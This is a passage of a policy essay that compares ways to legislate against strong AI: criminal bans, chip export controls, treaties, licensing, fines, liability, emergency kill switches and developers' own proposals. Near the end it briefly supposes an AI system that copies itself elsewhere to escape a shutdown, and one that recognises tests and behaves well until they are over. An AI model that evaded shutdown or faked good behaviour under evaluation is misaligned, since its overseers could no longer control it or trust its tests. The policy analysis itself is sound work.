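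Some projects would still escape prosecution. A government could run one in secret, and its prosecutors would be unlikely to charge the project's staff. Once someone has published a model's weights, thousands of people can run copies on ordinary rented computers, and investigators will not be able to tell from chip records which of them has made the model more dangerous.

Detection would also gradually become harder as training needed less computing. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations now takes about 32,000 chips, but if the computing needed for the same result halved every year, 1,000 chips would be enough after five years. The offence is therefore easiest to enforce now, and a legislature that waits for better evidence of danger may lose its best means of detection.

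### If the research moves abroad

Opponents of a national ban say that companies would move abroad, possibly to places with weaker safeguards. If a foreign laboratory were twice as dangerous as a domestic one doing the same work, a ban would reduce total risk only if less than half the work moved.

A country can make the offence apply to its own citizens wherever they are. This would deter an engineer who wants to come home, and a company that has customers or property in the country. It would have little effect on a foreign laboratory with foreign staff. Even for citizens, prosecutors would need evidence from abroad and a way to arrest the accused. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so the first country to ban strong AI would have trouble getting suspects extradited.

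Export controls restrict machines instead of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to stop shipments of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The United States could not do this alone, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. It would also need to catch smugglers, which Wiblin thinks majorities in both parties would support.

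The chip controls would fail if a foreign government could copy the finished models, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from American companies. Protecting the weights is therefore as important as controlling the chips. Even if both worked, they would only slow down a country determined to build its own chip industry.

A treaty could go further if the countries with the leading laboratories joined. The British parliamentarians who asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill also want Britain to use its G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing", Stan reports. A coalition without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading laboratories. Amodei thinks the United States should seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls, though China may ask for an end to them in return for signing.

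The best model for such a treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It requires every member to criminalise the acts it forbids, including when its own citizens commit them abroad, and it provides for international inspections. Members finished destroying all their declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so even a treaty with inspectors could not guarantee compliance.

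An AI treaty would need inspectors who could enter data centres and tell forbidden training from ordinary use, as well as consequences for a country that refused them entry. A strong-AI offence would have a clearer purpose under such a treaty than in one country alone, because each government could use it to keep its promise to the others. Extradition would also be easier, since the conduct would be a crime in every member country.

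### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar defend their bill's 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". American law is harsher on the obvious nuclear equivalent. Anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without the government's authority faces at least 25 years in prison, five more than the bill's maximum, and possibly life.

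Helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, a related crime, does carry a 20-year penalty. Building or running a reactor without a licence usually carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The main comparison is therefore wrong, though a sponsor could reasonably say that 20 years is within the range of nuclear penalties.

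The nuclear-weapons crime requires knowledge, whereas recklessness is enough under the AI bill. The nuclear crime is also part of a system that licenses and inspects lawful reactors. Inspectors can distinguish lawful from unlawful material by measuring it. Most power stations run on uranium in which about 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are fissile, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent. Inspectors would have no such measurement for when an assistant becomes a strong AI.

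### Licences and fines

A government could use prison more sparingly by borrowing from reactor law. It could license large training runs and make it a crime only to train without a licence or to lie to the licensing authority. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company used more than a certain amount of computing power without permission, or that someone knowingly gave a false answer, but the jury would not have to decide whether the model was strong AI.

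A fine has to outweigh the $40 billion to deter the company, but a regulator can prevent the company from earning that money by refusing it a licence beforehand, without proving anybody's guilt. This is probably the greatest practical advantage of licensing, but it depends on inspectors noticing an unlicensed run before it finishes.

Senator Hawley's 2025 bill resembles a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The company in the example takes in about $164 million a day, so it could treat that fine as a minor expense. The testing requirement matters more, but a company could avoid it by keeping its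 best model for its own research instead of releasing it.

Europe's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, and enforces these prohibitions only with fines. It does not prohibit building a strong AI. The makers of general-purpose models face a lower maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.8 billion for the example company, though the European Commission can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market.

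California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. The example company takes in the maximum fine of $1 million every nine minutes, so the size of the penalty will not deter anyone, but the law does help outsiders discover problems. That help may be limited. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and kept a separate one that it regards as its real policy, so a company can meet a reporting duty on paper while telling the public little.

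Fines could be larger. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, itself an AI developer, proposed civil penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with each violation. A company would then have more to lose from a second violation, but the first fine would still have to be enormous to outweigh the benefit of a forbidden model that put the company permanently ahead of its competitors.

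### Liability and compliance

A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of fixing a penalty in advance. *Keep the Future Human* recommends strict civil liability for anyone who develops a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Safe harbours would keep developers of more limited and controllable systems under the usual, milder rules. Company leaders could be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. This would give companies a reason to build safer kinds of AI without forbidding the others.

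Strict liability works best when the harm is large but the company can still pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would have a financial reason to spend only a fiftieth of what the precautions are worth to everybody else. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the whole amount, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

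Amodei wants to keep the ordinary rule that a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and he would not exempt companies just for complying with AI regulations. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks liability would be enough by itself. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants civil or criminal liability for people who create AI that does illegal things, and a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The ban would address harm too great for any court to remedy.

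Yu Chong would use criminal law to make companies manage themselves. Each company would analyse the risks of its data and algorithms, make its leaders responsible for prevention, appoint independent compliance staff and set up ways to uncover wrongdoing. A company that knew of a problem and failed to act when it could have prevented the harm might be guilty of a crime. A company that had put an effective compliance programme into practice would get a lighter penalty or none. China already has a similar offence for internet companies that refuse to carry out their network-security duties.

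This is a sensible way to deal with biased data or a faulty medical system. For strong AI it leaves a large gap, because Yu excludes dangers beyond what a company can explain and control, which are the ones that worry supporters of a ban. Another problem is that lighter penalties for companies with compliance programmes can also lead to more harm, as Admati and her colleagues find in their model of self-reporting. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the programmes without promising lighter penalties in return.

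### Emergency shutdown

Governments could also stop a dangerous system directly. Under the British amendment that Sobel and ControlAI proposed, data centres would have to install equipment to shut down AI systems and practise using it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government would give as much notice as possible of a shutdown order, so that the operator could challenge it in the High Court. Before restarting, data centres would have to deal with the cause of the shutdown and introduce monitoring.

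Besides offering protection, a six-week shutdown of all the example company's operations would cost it about $6.9 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine in the British draft, and nobody would have to prove a crime. But ministers might hesitate to order one if hospitals and banks relied on the same data centre. Giving notice also works better in a dispute about a building than in an emergency in which a system could copy itself elsewhere within hours.

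Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors of the American kill-switch bill, publicly asked Amodei in September to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models now and in the future. A law could require every large developer to provide such a certificate each year and make it a crime to knowingly provide a false one. False certification would be much easier to prosecute than the development of strong AI, and the authorities would learn early if a company could no longer honestly sign.

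### What the companies propose

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. InfoCom explains that government agencies or licensed testers would carry out the tests. The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

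The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of task that models can handle grows by about three-quarters in 90 days, so the delay would be substantial. Companies could keep using their previous models for this research in the meantime. Anthropic itself plans to test a wait of only 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

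Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. A careless company could write a risk report that met every formal requirement but revealed very little, and a test achieves nothing unless somebody can act on a bad result. The blocking power Amodei proposes would partly address this concern, but it would need clear limits and an agency willing to stop a product that investors and customers were waiting for.

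In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Pachocki proposes shared capability limits, which developers would raise as safety methods improved. The statement does not specify a figure for the first limit, an enforcer or a penalty.

Without these, each company would have as much reason to break the agreement as the company in the example has to break the law, and less reason to keep it. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. The pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is a good argument for making the limits binding on everyone.

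### Whether the milder measures are enough

Supporters of regulation can point to the evidence on corporate crime, which favours inspections and a mixture of measures over punishment alone. Buell, drawing on the failed prosecutions, would also put better regulation ahead of more indictments. A regulator can stop a training run on weaker proof than a criminal court needs and can reverse the decision if the danger turns out to be small. Regulation would also let people keep the benefits of advanced AI, which Amodei gives as one reason for rejecting a pause.

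Milder measures also have a better chance of becoming law. Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, overriding a presidential veto would still take 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Those Republicans seem more likely to support chip controls or incident reports than a ban with 20-year sentences. However, a compromise that overrode state AI laws could remove some of the protection that California already provides. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes months of negotiation over the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan safety bill that grew out of an attempt to override those laws.

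Supporters of a ban answer that a regulator has to be right every time. Companies would press it to approve each slightly stronger model, and no single approval would look like the one that gave up human control. Casar replied to Amodei, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, 2026). A waiting period would only delay such a system, and a fine or lawsuit would come afterwards.

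A ban could also slow openly declared projects without a single trial, an advantage not counted in calculations about punishment. Leading laboratories need billions of dollars from banks and shareholders, long contracts for chips and electricity, and thousands of skilled employees. Few lawful businesses would supply these to a company whose declared aim was a crime, even if the chance of conviction were low. A ban would have less effect on a company that called its work something else, and none on a government with its own money.

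A ban would still need most of what the milder plans provide, including chip records, inspectors, protected informants and a power to stop a training run. Without them, offenders would be unlikely to be caught, and a long prison sentence would not make up for that. Regulation also needs some criminal offences, at least for hiding a project or lying about it. The main disagreement is over a company that has told the truth, passed every test and shown that its safeguards have kept up with its model. Amodei would let that company build a more capable model, while Casar would refuse if the next model would be a superintelligence. The case for refusing is strongest if a system that powerful could recognise the tests and behave well until they were over.
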